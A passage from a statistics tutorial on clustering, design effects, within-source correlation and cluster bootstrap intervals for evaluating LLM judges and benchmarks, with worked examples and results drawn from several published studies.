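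One possible explanation is that the measure compares each item with itself, which could cancel much of what items from the same source have in common. Part of this is plausible, since the measure does not depend on whether a verdict is right. A topic on which a judge is consistently wrong therefore does not add to the loss.

However, subtracting repeat agreement can't remove much of a topic's effect for many of the judges. It would remove the effect completely only if the topic lowered agreement by the same amount under rewording and under plain repetition. If a difficult topic lowered agreement by 10 points under rewording and 2 under repetition, the difference would still contain 8 points. Repeat agreement was at least 99% in 33 of the 98 combinations of judge and task, which leaves almost no variation to subtract. Llama 3.1 8B repeated every coherence rating when the prompt was identical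 but changed a third of them when the wording changed. Subtracting its 100% repeat agreement from every item leaves the correlation within documents unchanged. MacKinnon and colleagues similarly note that subtracting each group's average in a regression removes the shared effect completely only when it is equally strong in every row.

Computing both intervals for plain accuracy, where nothing cancels, would test this directly. Bellibatlu and colleagues released the verdicts needed to do so, but their record-level table covers only the loss from rewording. Their result therefore does not justify ignoring topics in a study of accuracy. With five items per topic and a within-topic correlation of 0.3, clustering by topic would raise the standard error by a factor of 1.48.

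In another recent study, clustering at a higher level did change some conclusions. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested whether politically loaded wording shifts the opinions that language models express. Their data cover ten topics in up to three countries each, for a total of 23 topic-country combinations. All 40 of their comparisons were statistically significant when they treated the 23 combinations as independent, but 38 were when they clustered by topic. The two that lost significance had among the smallest effects, 0.34 and 0.37 points on a five-point scale.

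### When the claim is about judges in general

The record-level intervals in *JudgeSense* hold the set of judges fixed. They describe how the average loss might change with new documents or topics, but not with other judges. A claim about judges in general needs an interval that treats the judges as the sample.

The 25 judges are not independent draws either. Seven come from Alibaba, and models from one company share training data and methods, so they may be sensitive to wording in the same way. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore clustered the judges by vendor, the company that trained the model. They left out judges whose verdicts on identical prompts agreed less than 90% of the time, so the number of judges varies by task. The intervals below use their standard errors, with a multiplier above 1.96 because there are at most eight vendors.

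| Task | Judges | Vendors | Average loss | Standard error by vendor | 95% interval | Loss above 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 19 | 6 | 18.1 points | 2.6 | 11.4 to 24.8 | Yes |
| Factuality | 24 | 8 | 5.7 points | 1.2 | 2.9 to 8.5 | Yes |
| Preference | 20 | 7 | 4.5 points | 1.2 | 1.6 to 7.4 | Not established |
| Relevance | 24 | 8 | 3.4 points | 1.0 | 1.0 to 5.8 | Not established |

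These intervals are two to six times as wide as the record-level ones. The averages also differ slightly between the two tables, so the widths are easier to compare than the endpoints. Clustering by vendor raised the standard errors by a factor of 1.37 to 1.63 compared with treating every judge as independent. The team had set 2 points as the smallest loss that matters in practice. All four tasks passed that threshold when the judges were treated as independent, but only coherence and factuality passed after clustering. Preference failed only because of the correction for testing four tasks at once. The loss from rewording remained significantly above zero for all four tasks.

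Results based on judges from a single vendor can be misleading. An earlier version of the study used three judges, all from Anthropic, and concluded that the choice of task matters more than the choice of judge. In the current version, the gap on coherence between the most and least sensitive judges is 27 points, larger than the typical judge's gap between its best and worst tasks. The team withdrew the claim, explaining that the original comparison had measured how similar three models from one family are.

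The eight vendors are not a random sample, and they don't include OpenAI. Didenko and colleagues express the same reservation about their own panel of twenty models. But relatively few companies train models that people use as judges, so these eight may be a large share of them. If so, by the argument of Abadie and colleagues, the vendor-level standard errors could be somewhat too large for claims about today's vendors, though not for claims about future ones.

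### Wrong cluster labels

Clustering on the right level works only if the data label that level correctly. In an earlier version of the record-level analysis, the *JudgeSense* code inferred each item's source from the item's name. For factuality and preference, this gave every item its own source, so the code counted 250 and 130 records instead of 125 and 68. The team therefore published item-level intervals for those tasks but labelled them source-level.

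The data set already had a field with the correct record for each item, but the code didn't read it. The code now reads that field and stops with an error if it can't read a record's label, whereas before it fell back on the item without warning.

Counting the clusters would have revealed this mistake, since having as many clusters as items means the analysis has not grouped any. Cluster sizes are also worth checking. Each factuality record supplies one accurate and one inaccurate statement, so every cluster in that task should contain exactly two items.

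Inconsistent spelling can also split a group. Didenko and colleagues found that their file spelled the names of its two value scales in four ways, some with "vs" and some with "vs.", so software that grouped rows by exact text would treat them as four scales. Splitting a source this way usually makes the interval too narrow, because the calculation drops the cross-products between the parts.

Another risk is clustering on the wrong column. *JudgeSense* lists both the vendor that trained each judge and the provider that ran it. Three different providers ran Alibaba's seven judges, and one of them, Hugging Face, also ran models from Google and Meta. Clustering by provider would have separated related judges and grouped unrelated ones.

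### Pairs that share a member

So far every row has belonged to one group at each level, but a row that compares two texts from different sources belongs to two. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems that comment on research papers write more comments on weaker ones. They defined quality in four ways, such as by citations or reviewers' scores. For each definition, they took ten strong and ten weak papers and compared every weak paper with every strong one, which gave 400 pairs from only 74 different papers.

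The best system gave the weaker paper more comments in 83% of pairs. If the 400 pairs were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 79% to 87%. The researchers report 73% to 91%, about 2.4 times as wide.

Ordinary clustering can't produce that interval. Pairs that share a paper belong in the same cluster, and every weak paper is paired with every strong one, so all 100 pairs for a given definition of quality end up in one cluster. Nguyen and colleagues instead use a bootstrap that redraws papers rather than pairs. Each of its 5,000 rounds draws ten strong and ten weak papers for each definition and forms all the pairs again.

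The design effect shows why the pairs carry so little information. Each pair shares its weak paper with nine other pairs and its strong paper with another nine, so the design effect is

1 + 9 × ρ(same weak paper) + 9 × ρ(same strong paper).

An interval 2.4 times as wide means a design effect of about 6, so the two correlations average a little under 0.3.

Adding pairs therefore narrows the interval only to the extent that it adds papers. For a system based on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the researchers also used 30 strong and 30 weak papers per definition, which gives 3,600 pairs, nine times as many as before. If the pairs were independent, the interval would have become a third as wide. It shrank from 26 points to 15, a factor of 1.7, which is what three times as many papers should give.

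Some papers appear under more than one definition of quality, and the bootstrap still resamples each appearance separately, as if they were independent. This affects few papers in the smaller set, but in the larger set 197 different papers fill 240 places, so its intervals may be slightly too narrow.

Pairs that share a text are easier to handle when all the texts come from one source. In Mikhailov and colleagues' benchmark, overlapping pairs always come from the same instruction, so clustering by instruction accounts for all the overlaps.

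### Questions crossed with profiles

A row can also belong to two groups when a study pairs every unit of one kind with every unit of another. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues wrote 2,700 short user profiles that varied in politics, race, gender, age and education, and asked models survey questions after each profile. Each answer shares its question with some rows and its profile with others. A judge test has the same layout if the judge grades every question under several reader profiles or several wordings of the instruction.

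*Two-way clustering* allows for both kinds of correlation. It assumes that two rows are independent only if they share neither a question nor a profile. MacKinnon and colleagues give the variance as

variance clustered by question + variance clustered by profile − variance clustered by the combination of the two.

The last term is needed because the first two both count the cross-products between rows that share a question and a profile. Clustering only by the combination of question and profile is a much weaker correction, and with one row per combination it is the same as not clustering.

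Suppose Judge A's four verdicts per question come from the same four profiles, and that the judge agrees with humans on 9, 8, 7 and 4 of the ten questions under them. The average is 7, so the deviations add up to 2, 1, 0 and −3 by profile, and their squares sum to 14. The corresponding sum by question was 17.6, and the squared deviations of single rows came to 8.4. The two-way total is 17.6 + 14 − 8.4 = 23.2, which gives a standard error of √23.2/40, or 0.120, compared with 0.105 for questions alone. (Both figures leave out the correction for small numbers of clusters, which four profiles would badly need.)

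If the judge had instead agreed on seven questions under every profile, the profile sum would be zero and the total only 9.2. The two-way standard error would then be 0.076, smaller than the one for questions alone. In some data the total is negative, which is impossible for a variance. As one remedy, MacKinnon and colleagues mention leaving out the subtracted term, which makes the interval wider.

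Two-way clustering is necessary only if the claim extends to both new questions and new profiles. If the four profiles are all that a company uses, an analyst can cluster by question alone. If they represent readers in general, they are a very small sample.

*JudgeSense* also has a crossed structure, since all the judges in a task receive the same items. Neither of its analyses covers new judges and new sources together. A rough calculation from its published figures, which adds the record-level and vendor-level variances without the subtracted term, gives standard errors 3% to 14% larger than the vendor-level ones. Coherence and factuality would still pass the 2-point threshold, and preference and relevance would still not.

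## Measuring within-source correlation

An analyst can compute a clustered standard error without knowing ρ, the within-source correlation. But that standard error describes only one study, and ρ helps show how much another row per question would add, or whether two studies have similar clustering. For Judge A, working backwards from the two standard errors gave a ρ of roughly 0.4. The usual direct estimate comes from *analysis of variance*, which compares the differences between questions with the differences between rows of the same question.

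### The analysis-of-variance estimate

The method uses two averages of squared differences, called *mean squares*. The between-question mean square measures how far the question averages lie from the overall average. With *G* questions and *m* rows on each, it is

between = *m* × (sum of squared distances of the question averages from the overall average) / (*G* − 1).

Judge A's ten percentages have squared distances from 70% that add up to 1.10, so the result is 4 × 1.10/9, or 0.489.

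The within-question mean square measures how far the rows lie from the average of their own question:

within = (sum of squared distances of the rows from their question's average) / (*n* − *G*).

The five questions on which all four verdicts match add nothing to this sum. The four questions with a 3–1 split add 0.75 each, and the one with a 2–2 split adds 1. The total is 4.0, and dividing by 40 − 10 gives 0.133.

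If the rows were independent, both mean squares would estimate σ², the variance of a single row. With a correlation of ρ inside each question, the between-question mean square is σ²[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ] on average, and the within-question one is σ²(1 − ρ). Solving these two equations for ρ gives the estimator:

ρ = (between − within) / [between + (*m* − 1) × within].

For Judge A, the within-source correlation is 0.356/0.889, or 0.40. The design effect is then 1 + 3 × 0.40 = 2.2, so the 40 verdicts give about as much information as 18 independent ones.

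The direct ratio of the squared standard errors, 0.111²/0.072², gives a slightly higher design effect of 2.33. Both calculations use the between-question mean square of 0.489, which divided by 40 is exactly the squared source-level standard error. They differ in the variance of a single row, which is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in the row-level formula and 0.222 in the analysis of variance. The smaller figure is too low because it measures each row's distance from the average of the same 40 rows. The shortfall would be one part in 40 if the rows were independent, but it is one part in 18 because these rows carry only as much information as 18 independent rows. With 100 questions, the two design effects would be almost identical.

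When questions have different numbers of rows, the *m* in the estimator becomes

[*n* − (sum of squared source sizes)/*n*] / (*G* − 1).

In the earlier example of 90 questions with two rows each and ten with 42 each, the group size used to estimate ρ is 5.8, close to the plain average of 6 rows per question. Converting ρ into a design effect requires the row-weighted average, which is 30.

### Testing for correlation

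The ratio of the two mean squares, called *F*, should be close to 1 if rows from the same question are no more alike than other rows. For Judge A it is 0.489/0.133, or 3.67. The standard F test compares this ratio with the F distribution for 9 and 30 degrees of freedom, the two divisors used above. A ratio this large or larger would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time.

That calculation assumes that scores are normally distributed, and yes-or-no verdicts are not. A *permutation test* avoids this assumption. The analyst shuffles the 28 agreements and 12 disagreements at random across the 40 places in the table and recalculates *F* each time. The p-value is the share of several thousand shuffles in which *F* is at least as large as in the real data. Judge A's table is small enough to count every possible arrangement, and *F* is at least 3.67 in 1.1% of them. Most of those give exactly 3.67,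 the same as the real table, because 40 yes-or-no verdicts can produce only a limited number of different values of *F*.

This is stronger evidence than the count of questions that were all right or all wrong, which would occur by chance about one time in thirteen. That count gives question 10, where the judge got nothing right, the same weight as a question where it got everything right. For a judge that agrees with humans 70% of the time, four disagreements on one question are much less likely by chance than four agreements.

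The conclusion an analyst can draw from a permutation test depends on what is shuffled. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested whether different judges make the same mistakes for reasons beyond item difficulty. It shuffled each judge's errors only among items on which human annotators disagreed to a similar extent. The average correlation between judges in the shuffled data was still 0.060, because the judges still made more errors on harder items. The correlation in the original data was 0.391, higher than in any of the 10,000 shuffles.

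A non-significant F test does not justify a row-level interval. Suppose the true correlation is 0.2 in a study of ten questions with four rows each. The design effect is 1.6, so a row-level interval labelled 95% would contain the true value only about 88% of the time. With normally distributed scores, the F test would detect this correlation at the 5% level in about 39% of such studies. An analyst who clustered only after a significant test would therefore wrongly use the row-level interval in most such studies.

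The F test also detects only positive correlation. For the judge that always answers "A", the pair averages are identical, so *F* is zero and the p-value is 1, even though ρ is −1.

A clear correlation also doesn't prove that an analyst should cluster. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) grouped the problems of the mathematics test MATH-500 into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty and estimated a ρ of 0.40. When each simulated test used problems from only 12 of the combinations, intervals that treated problems as independent contained the target score 58% of the time. When every test had the same mix of combinations, these intervals contained it 99% of the time. The problems were equally alike in both cases, so the difference came from the sampling. This supports choosing the clustering level based on how the data were collected.

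### How uncertain the estimate is

With few sources, an estimate of ρ is very imprecise. For Judge A, the standard 95% interval based on the F distribution runs from about 0.10 to 0.75, so the design effect could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.3. This range is approximate because it again assumes normally distributed scores. Adding rows to the same ten questions would not help much, because the uncertainty comes mainly from having only ten question averages to compare.

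Qiu measured how much estimates vary in practice using GSM-Symbolic, another mathematics test, which creates many versions of a school problem from one template by changing details such as the numbers. Qiu repeatedly drew a pilot sample of 15 original questions, with 40 templates made from them, and estimated the correlation between versions of the same template. This sample was adequate when the score was the share of attempts a model solved. The median estimate was 0.74, and 90% of estimates fell between 0.66 and 0.85. The same number of sources was nearly useless when the score was the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, for which the median was 0.28 and the range was 0.00 to 0.61.

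Small negative estimates are common when the true ρ is near zero. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, two of the nine comparisons on the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro gave −0.0002 and −0.0003. Replacing negative estimates with zero makes sense if a negative correlation is impossible, but it biases an average of many estimates upwards. As a check on the code, the same study assigned the questions to 14 random groups instead of the real subjects, and the estimated correlation fell to about zero, as it should.

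Grouping questions by the results themselves can produce correlation even if the questions have no common source. When the study divided the questions into four groups by how many of the ten models had answered them correctly, the median correlation rose from 0.001 to 0.019.

### Each quantity has its own correlation

The same rows can give different values of ρ for different recorded quantities, so the analyst has to estimate ρ from the quantity the interval is for.

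Suppose each question comes with one correct and one incorrect answer, and a judge accepts or rejects each. The judge is right 80% of the time on both kinds of answer, and its errors are independent. If each row records whether the judge agreed with the human label, the two rows from a question have a correlation of zero. If each row instead records "accept" or "reject", the correlation is −0.36, because a judge that is usually right tends to accept one answer and reject the other. An analyst who used −0.36 to calculate the confidence interval for accuracy would make it too narrow.

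Raw verdicts also reflect how much the judged texts differ. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade short science answers against ten-point checklists. KR-20, which measures how consistently the checklist points rank the answers, was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the error-free labels, so it gave almost no information about the judge. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

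Like KR-20, ρ depends on how much of the variation lies between units. A ρ measured on questions of very mixed difficulty will usually be too high for a set of about equally hard questions, even with the same judge. ρ also varies between systems on the same questions. Qiu estimated it for 129 systems on the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which come from 12 code repositories. The median correlation between tasks from the same repository was 0.034, and 90% of the systems fell between 0.007 and 0.073. Some of that spread is estimation error, since there are only 12 repositories.

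Differences between two systems' scores also need their own correlation estimate. As with the loss from rewording described earlier, subtracting one score from the other removes a question's difficulty only if it affects both scores equally. In the MMLU-Pro comparisons, the estimates ranged from slightly below zero to 0.036, depending only on which two models the study compared.

### Rows, repeats and judges

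Studies of judges report three correlations that use the same formulas but differ in what changes from one row to the next.

| Correlation | What stays the same | What changes | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a source | Question and judge | The answer or pair being judged | More answers to the same question add little |
| Between repeats | Question, answer and judge | Only the run | Asking again adds little |
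| Between judges | Question and answer | The judge | Another judge's vote adds little |

A correlation measured on one kind of same-source rows cannot be used for another kind. For example, a judge that always gives the same verdict on identical text has a repeat correlation of 1, but its errors on two different answers to the same question could still be independent.

An analyst can compute an interval clustered by question without separating the three. But the distinction matters when someone uses ρ from one study to predict the precision of another.

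Most tests of judges need the correlation among answers to the same question, but researchers have measured it less than any other kind. Zhu's study allows a rough calculation. The judge was wrong on 85 of 1,800 checklist verdicts (4.7%), and the answers came from 13 questions. If the verdicts were independent, the 95% interval would run from 3.7% to 5.7%. Zhu resampled whole questions and obtained 2.6% to 6.9%, about 2.2 times as wide. That implies a design effect of 4.8 and, with about 138 verdicts per question, a ρ of only 0.03. This estimate is imprecise because there are so few questions.

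The checklists explain part of this clustering. All answers to a question share the same ten checklist points, and five of the 130 points account for 25 of the 85 errors. A badly worded point can cause the judge to make errors on several answers to the same question.

Measurements of models answering questions are more direct and show how strongly ρ depends on the source. In Qiu's data, versions of one mathematics template, which are near-copies of a problem, had a correlation of 0.74, while tasks from one code repository, which are more varied, had a correlation of about 0.03. A test with 100 mathematics problems from only ten templates therefore has a design effect of 7.7 and is about as informative as 13 independent problems. Row-level intervals for such a test contained the target score about half the time. Judges might show a similar contrast between lightly edited versions of one answer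 and answers written by different models, but these figures don't measure that.

Correlations are much higher when the rows are repeats of the same verdict. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) asked seven open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters to decide whether an answer matched a reference solution. They used three prompts and asked for each verdict ten times, with output set to vary between runs. On the 150 VerifyBench items, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across the 21 combinations of model and prompt. Ten repeated verdicts therefore gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

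With VerifyBench's own prompt, Qwen3-1.7B varied most, with a ρ of 0.503. Ten repeated verdicts from it would be worth 1.81 independent verdicts, twenty would be worth 1.89, and no number would be worth more than 1.99. Twenty verdicts from the most consistent model would be worth 1.12. The correlation had no apparent relation to model size.

Zhang and Martinez calculated ρ separately for correct and incorrect answers, then combined the results. If they had pooled the answers first, an accurate judge would have seemed to have a very high ρ simply because it accepted correct answers and rejected incorrect ones. They also used at most one answer per question, so their values don't measure how similar a judge's errors are across different answers to the same question.

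More recent models are similarly consistent. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), language models scored 18 simulated counselling transcripts three times each. The correlation between runs was 0.85 for GPT-5.5, 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.94 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. With only 18 transcripts, the interval for GPT-5.5 is wide, from 0.71 to 0.94.

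Researchers usually present these correlations as measures of reliability, where higher is better. *The Coin Flip Judge?* cites a convention that calls an intraclass correlation below 0.60 "poor to moderate". By that standard, Qwen3-1.7B has poor reliability. Yet its repeats add more information than those of any other model under the same prompt, because repeating a question adds less when a judge answers consistently.

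Software often reports a second, higher correlation for the average of all the runs. For GPT-5.5 it is 0.94, compared with 0.85 for a single run. The design effect formula uses the single-run value.

ρ is easy to misread when the rows mix repeated verdicts on the same answer with verdicts on different answers. Suppose Judge A's four verdicts per question are on four different answers, and a team runs each of them five times, with a correlation of 0.9 between repeats. There are now 200 rows, 20 per question. Each row has a correlation of 0.9 with its four repeats and 0.40 with the 15 verdicts on other answers, so the average is 0.51. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.9 + 15 × 0.40, or 10.6, so the 200 rows are equivalent to 19 independent ones, compared with 18 for the original 40. ρ is higher because most of the new rows are near-duplicates, not because the judge's errors have become more alike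 across answers.

**Different judges on the same item.** *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and a judge's answer counted as an error if it differed from their most common label. Across the 36 pairs of judges, the correlation between errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. The earlier estimate that the nine votes are worth 2.18 independent ones has a 95% interval from 2.07 to 2.31.

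The last four judges added very little, since five judges were already worth 1.96 independent votes on average. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, almost the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. In a simulation where the judges kept their individual error rates but voted independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. Changing the prompt's wording or the order of the labels barely affected the effective number of votes, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. On 1,000 response pairs from RewardBench, the same nine judges were worth 1.99 votes.

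Judges from different companies still made correlated errors, and the three most strongly correlated pairs of judges in the study each combined models from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found the same with newer models. The errors of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56 on 400 RewardBench pairs, so their three votes were worth 1.41 independent votes. Frontier models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of smaller open-weight models, and a mixed panel of eleven judges was worth 3.83 independent votes. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges, because the smaller models made more mistakes. The effective number of votes describes the variance of the judges' average error rate and does not predict which panel will be more accurate.

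These studies calculate the correlation for each pair of judges and average the results. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) instead uses a two-way analysis of variance, which separates differences between items, differences between raters and the remaining variation. This suits a study in which the same raters score every item, because a harsh rater is harsh on all of them. Answers usually can't be matched across questions in this way, since the first answer to one question has no special connection with the first answer to the next. The one-way version used for Judge A is the right choice for them.

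## Computing the interval for an average

After choosing a clustering level, an analyst can compute the interval for an average score with either a formula based on a total for each source or a bootstrap that resamples whole sources.

### The clustered standard error

For *n* rows from *G* sources, the formula method has five steps:

1. Average all *n* rows.
2. Within each source, add up the deviations of its rows from that average.
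3. Square the *G* totals and add the squares together.
4. Multiply by *G*/(*G* − 1), take the square root and divide by *n*. This is the source-level standard error.
5. Find the 95% multiplier in the t distribution with *G* − 1 degrees of freedom, and extend the interval that many standard errors to either side of the average.

For Judge A, the squared totals add up to 17.6, as before, and the standard error is 0.111. The t multiplier for 9 degrees of freedom is 2.26, larger than 1.96 because a standard error estimated from ten sources is uncertain. The interval therefore extends 25 points to either side of 70%, from 45% to 95%.

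The row-level interval runs from 56% to 84%, so the source-level interval is nearly 1.8 times as wide. Clustering accounts for a factor of 1.53 and the t multiplier for a factor of 1.15. With 100 sources, the t multiplier would be 1.98, and almost all of the extra width would come from clustering.

When every source has the same number of rows, as here, the usual t interval for the *G* source averages gives the same result, so a spreadsheet can do the whole calculation.

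### The cluster bootstrap

The *cluster bootstrap* replaces the formula with repeated redrawing:

1. Draw *G* sources at random, putting each one back after drawing it.
2. Keep all the rows of every drawn source. If a source comes up twice, include its rows twice and count it as two sources.
3. Recompute the average.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 many times, for example 10,000.
5. Sort the results and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval.

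One redraw of Judge A's questions might pick 3, 10, 6, 1, 10, 8, 2, 5, 9 and 4. Question 10 appears twice and question 7 is left out. These ten draws contain 25 agreements in 40 verdicts, so the average is 62.5%.

Judge A's dataset is small enough to work out the exact probability of every possible average. The 2.5th percentile is 47.5% and the 97.5th is 90%. The averages move in steps of 2.5 points, and the upper cut-off lies very close to a step, so some runs of 10,000 redraws would put the upper end at 87.5% instead of 90%.

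The bootstrap interval is 42.5 points wide, compared with 50 for the formula. The percentile method leaves out the *G*/(*G* − 1) correction and the t multiplier, both of which noticeably widen the formula's interval when there are only ten sources. The bootstrap interval extends further below 70% than above it because question 10, with no agreements, is much further below the average than any question is above it.

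*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) uses this method in its tests of judges that pick the best of four answers to a prompt. It redraws the prompts 5,000 times and keeps all four answers to each prompt it draws. More redraws make the percentiles more stable, but they can't make up for having too few source questions.

An easy mistake in step 2 is to select all rows whose source appears on the list of drawn sources, which keeps only one copy of a source that was drawn twice. With many sources, this makes the interval about a quarter too narrow. *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how misleading context affects models, avoids the problem by weighting each row by the number of times its source was drawn. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) gives each copy a new identifier. New identifiers are necessary when the calculation inside each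 redraw also groups rows by source, because the copies would otherwise merge into one large cluster.

### Other ways to redraw the rows

Several plausible alternatives give an interval of the wrong width or for a different quantity. The *single-draw bootstrap* redraws sources but takes only one random row from each. The *two-stage bootstrap*, or hierarchical bootstrap, redraws sources and then redraws the rows within each of them. An analyst can also take the majority vote of each source's rows and bootstrap those votes.

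In a 2026 simulation, the job-search company Indeed compared these methods on a model that sorts inputs into four categories and is right 70% of the time. Each trial had 200 inputs with five runs each, and a method's coverage is the share of trials in which its interval contained 70%. With 2,000 trials, coverage figures near 95% are accurate to about one percentage point. The table also shows each method's standard error for Judge A.

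| Method | Standard error for Judge A | Coverage in the simulation | Average width in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster bootstrap | 0.105 | 95.2% | 5.9 points |
| Two-stage bootstrap | 0.116 | 98.9% | 7.8 points |
| Single-draw bootstrap | 0.145 | 100.0% | 12.7 points |
| Majority vote per source | not comparable | 0.0% | 8.9 points |

The reported score averages all five runs, which makes it more precise than a score from one run per input. The single-draw interval describes the less precise score, so it doesn't suit the average, even if the system will make only one call per input. In the simulation, the single-draw interval was 12.7 points wide with five runs, the same width as an ordinary bootstrap interval with one run.

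The two-stage method counts part of the variation twice. A source's average already depends on which rows it happened to get, so redrawing whole sources captures that variation along with the real differences between sources. Redrawing the rows as well adds the row variation again. *Rank Intraclass Correlation for Clustered Data* describes a related problem in which the second stage picks the same row twice, making rows from one source look more alike than they are.

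When each source has only a few rows, redrawing the rows as well as the sources makes the interval for the average too wide. The case for this two-stage bootstrap is that resampling should imitate the way the data arose. *Bootstrapping Clustered Data in R using lmeresampler* (2021), for example, recommends redrawing both schools and students if a study sampled both. This principle is still a sensible guide to whether an analyst should redraw the sources at all.

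Redrawing only the rows, with the sources held fixed, gives the right interval for a claim about those exact sources but a far too narrow one for a claim about new sources. For Judge A, it gives a standard error of 0.05. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), which evaluates AI agents that operate computers, shows how unreliable such narrow intervals can be. In its simulations, redrawing only the repeated runs gave intervals that contained the true value 17% of the time. Also redrawing the configurations of each task raised this coverage to 56%, and adding the task scenarios, the top level, raised it to 95%.

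Majority voting failed in Indeed's simulation because it changes the quantity being measured. If there are only two possible labels and each verdict is independently right 70% of the time, the majority of five verdicts is right 84% of the time. An interval around the vote's accuracy will rarely contain a single verdict's accuracy, and in the simulation it never did. With two runs per input, coverage was a normal 95.3%, because breaking ties at random makes a vote of two equivalent to a single verdict.

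If a company will use the majority of five verdicts, the accuracy of that majority vote is the right thing to measure. A majority vote makes sense only for repeated verdicts on the same item, so it wouldn't be useful for Judge A if its four verdicts per question are on four different answers.

### Weak and strong clustering

Indeed's simulation is a weak test of methods for clustered data because the within-source correlation was only about 0.025. The chance of a correct answer depended only on the input's true category, ranging from 62% to 77% across the four categories, so no input was harder than others in its category. With five runs per input, the design effect was just 1.1, and even a row-level interval, which treats all 1,000 results as independent, would have had about 94% coverage.

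The variance formulas show what would happen with stronger clustering. For *m* rows per source, the average has a true variance of

[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*m*] × σ²/*G*,

which is the design-effect formula in another form. With many sources, the cluster bootstrap gives this variance. The single-draw method gives σ²/*G*, as if each source had one row. The two-stage method gives

[ρ + (2 − 1/*m*) × (1 − ρ)/*m*] × σ²/*G*,

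where the factor 2 − 1/*m* is the double counting. For Indeed's setting, these formulas predict widths of 6.0, 12.7 and 7.8 points for the cluster, single-draw and two-stage methods, almost exactly the simulated ones.

The next table shows the coverage that the same formulas predict with five rows per source and many sources. The middle value of ρ is the estimate for Judge A. The highest is close to the median of 0.744 that Zhou and colleagues found for repeated runs on programming problems.

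| ρ | Row-level interval | Cluster bootstrap | Two-stage bootstrap | Single-draw bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 94% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 78% | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| 0.75 | 67% | 95% | 96% | 97% |

As ρ rises, the three bootstraps that redraw sources become more alike, and the row-level interval gets much worse. The choice between a one-stage and a two-stage bootstrap therefore matters most when clustering is weak. Redrawing sources matters more than the number of stages when clustering is strong.

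Zhou and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They used the two-stage version, and their typical interval was 2.05 times as wide as the row-level one. The median correlation implies a ratio of 1.99 for a correct interval and about 2.04 for a two-stage one, so the second stage widened their interval very little. The correlation that Indeed simulated was extremely small, as it also acknowledges. In its own comparison of two prompting methods on MMLU-Pro, the correlation between repeated differences on the same question ranged from about 0 to 0.89.

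The theoretical support for the cluster bootstrap holds even when clustering is strong. In *Bootstrapping clustered data*, Field and Welsh (2007) studied two models of clustered data. In one of them, the random-effect model, all rows from a source share a random shift. They found that the cluster bootstrap's variance estimate is consistent under both models, meaning it approaches the true variance as the data grow. A bootstrap based on residuals was consistent under only one of the models.

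That result is about large samples. Indeed reports that Field and Welsh also ran simulations with far fewer clusters, in which the cluster bootstrap consistently underestimated the variance. This is at least partly because the bootstrap omits the factor *G*/(*G* − 1). The omission lowers the variance by 10% with ten sources but by only 0.5% with the 200 in Indeed's simulation, so the two sets of results are compatible.

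Anglin viewed the two-stage method more favourably. In simulations of texts grouped by author, it was more accurate than the cluster bootstrap when each author had written a moderate number of texts, but too conservative when each had written only a few. The second stage may add an overestimate that partly cancels the cluster bootstrap's underestimate. For Judge A, the cluster bootstrap's standard error of 0.105 is below the corrected value of 0.111, and the two-stage value of 0.116 is above it. But the overestimate depends on ρ and *m*, while the underestimate depends on *G*, so the two won't necessarily balance. Correcting directly for the number of sources is more reliable.

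### Weighting rows or weighting sources

When sources have different numbers of rows, there are two averages to choose from. The row-weighted average counts every row equally, so sources with more rows have more influence. The source-weighted average first averages the rows within each source, then counts every source equally.

If Judge A had given 24 verdicts on question 10 instead of four, and all 24 were wrong, the row-weighted average would be 28 agreements in 60 rows, or 47%. The ten percentages in Judge A's table would not change, so the source-weighted average would still be 70%.

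The interval for the source-weighted average is still 45% to 95%. For the row-weighted average, the five-step formula gives a standard error of 0.214 and an interval from just below 0% to 95%. An impossible lower limit is a sign that one source dominates the calculation.

The same imbalance affects the bootstrap. As MacKinnon and colleagues point out, each redraw contains the same number of clusters, but the number of rows varies when clusters are unequal in size. In this example, about 35% of redraws would leave out question 10, and those redraws would have 40 rows and an average of around 78%. A redraw that picked it twice would have 80 rows and an average of around 31%. The division by the number of rows has to use that redraw's count, not the original 60.

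The cluster bootstrap determines how rows are redrawn, but the analyst must also choose how to weight them. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) make this distinction explicit in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, which tests models on 154 questions about data from 24 source tables. Their bootstrap redraws the tables but gives each question equal weight in the score. To weight sources equally instead, an analyst would replace each source's rows with their average before redrawing.

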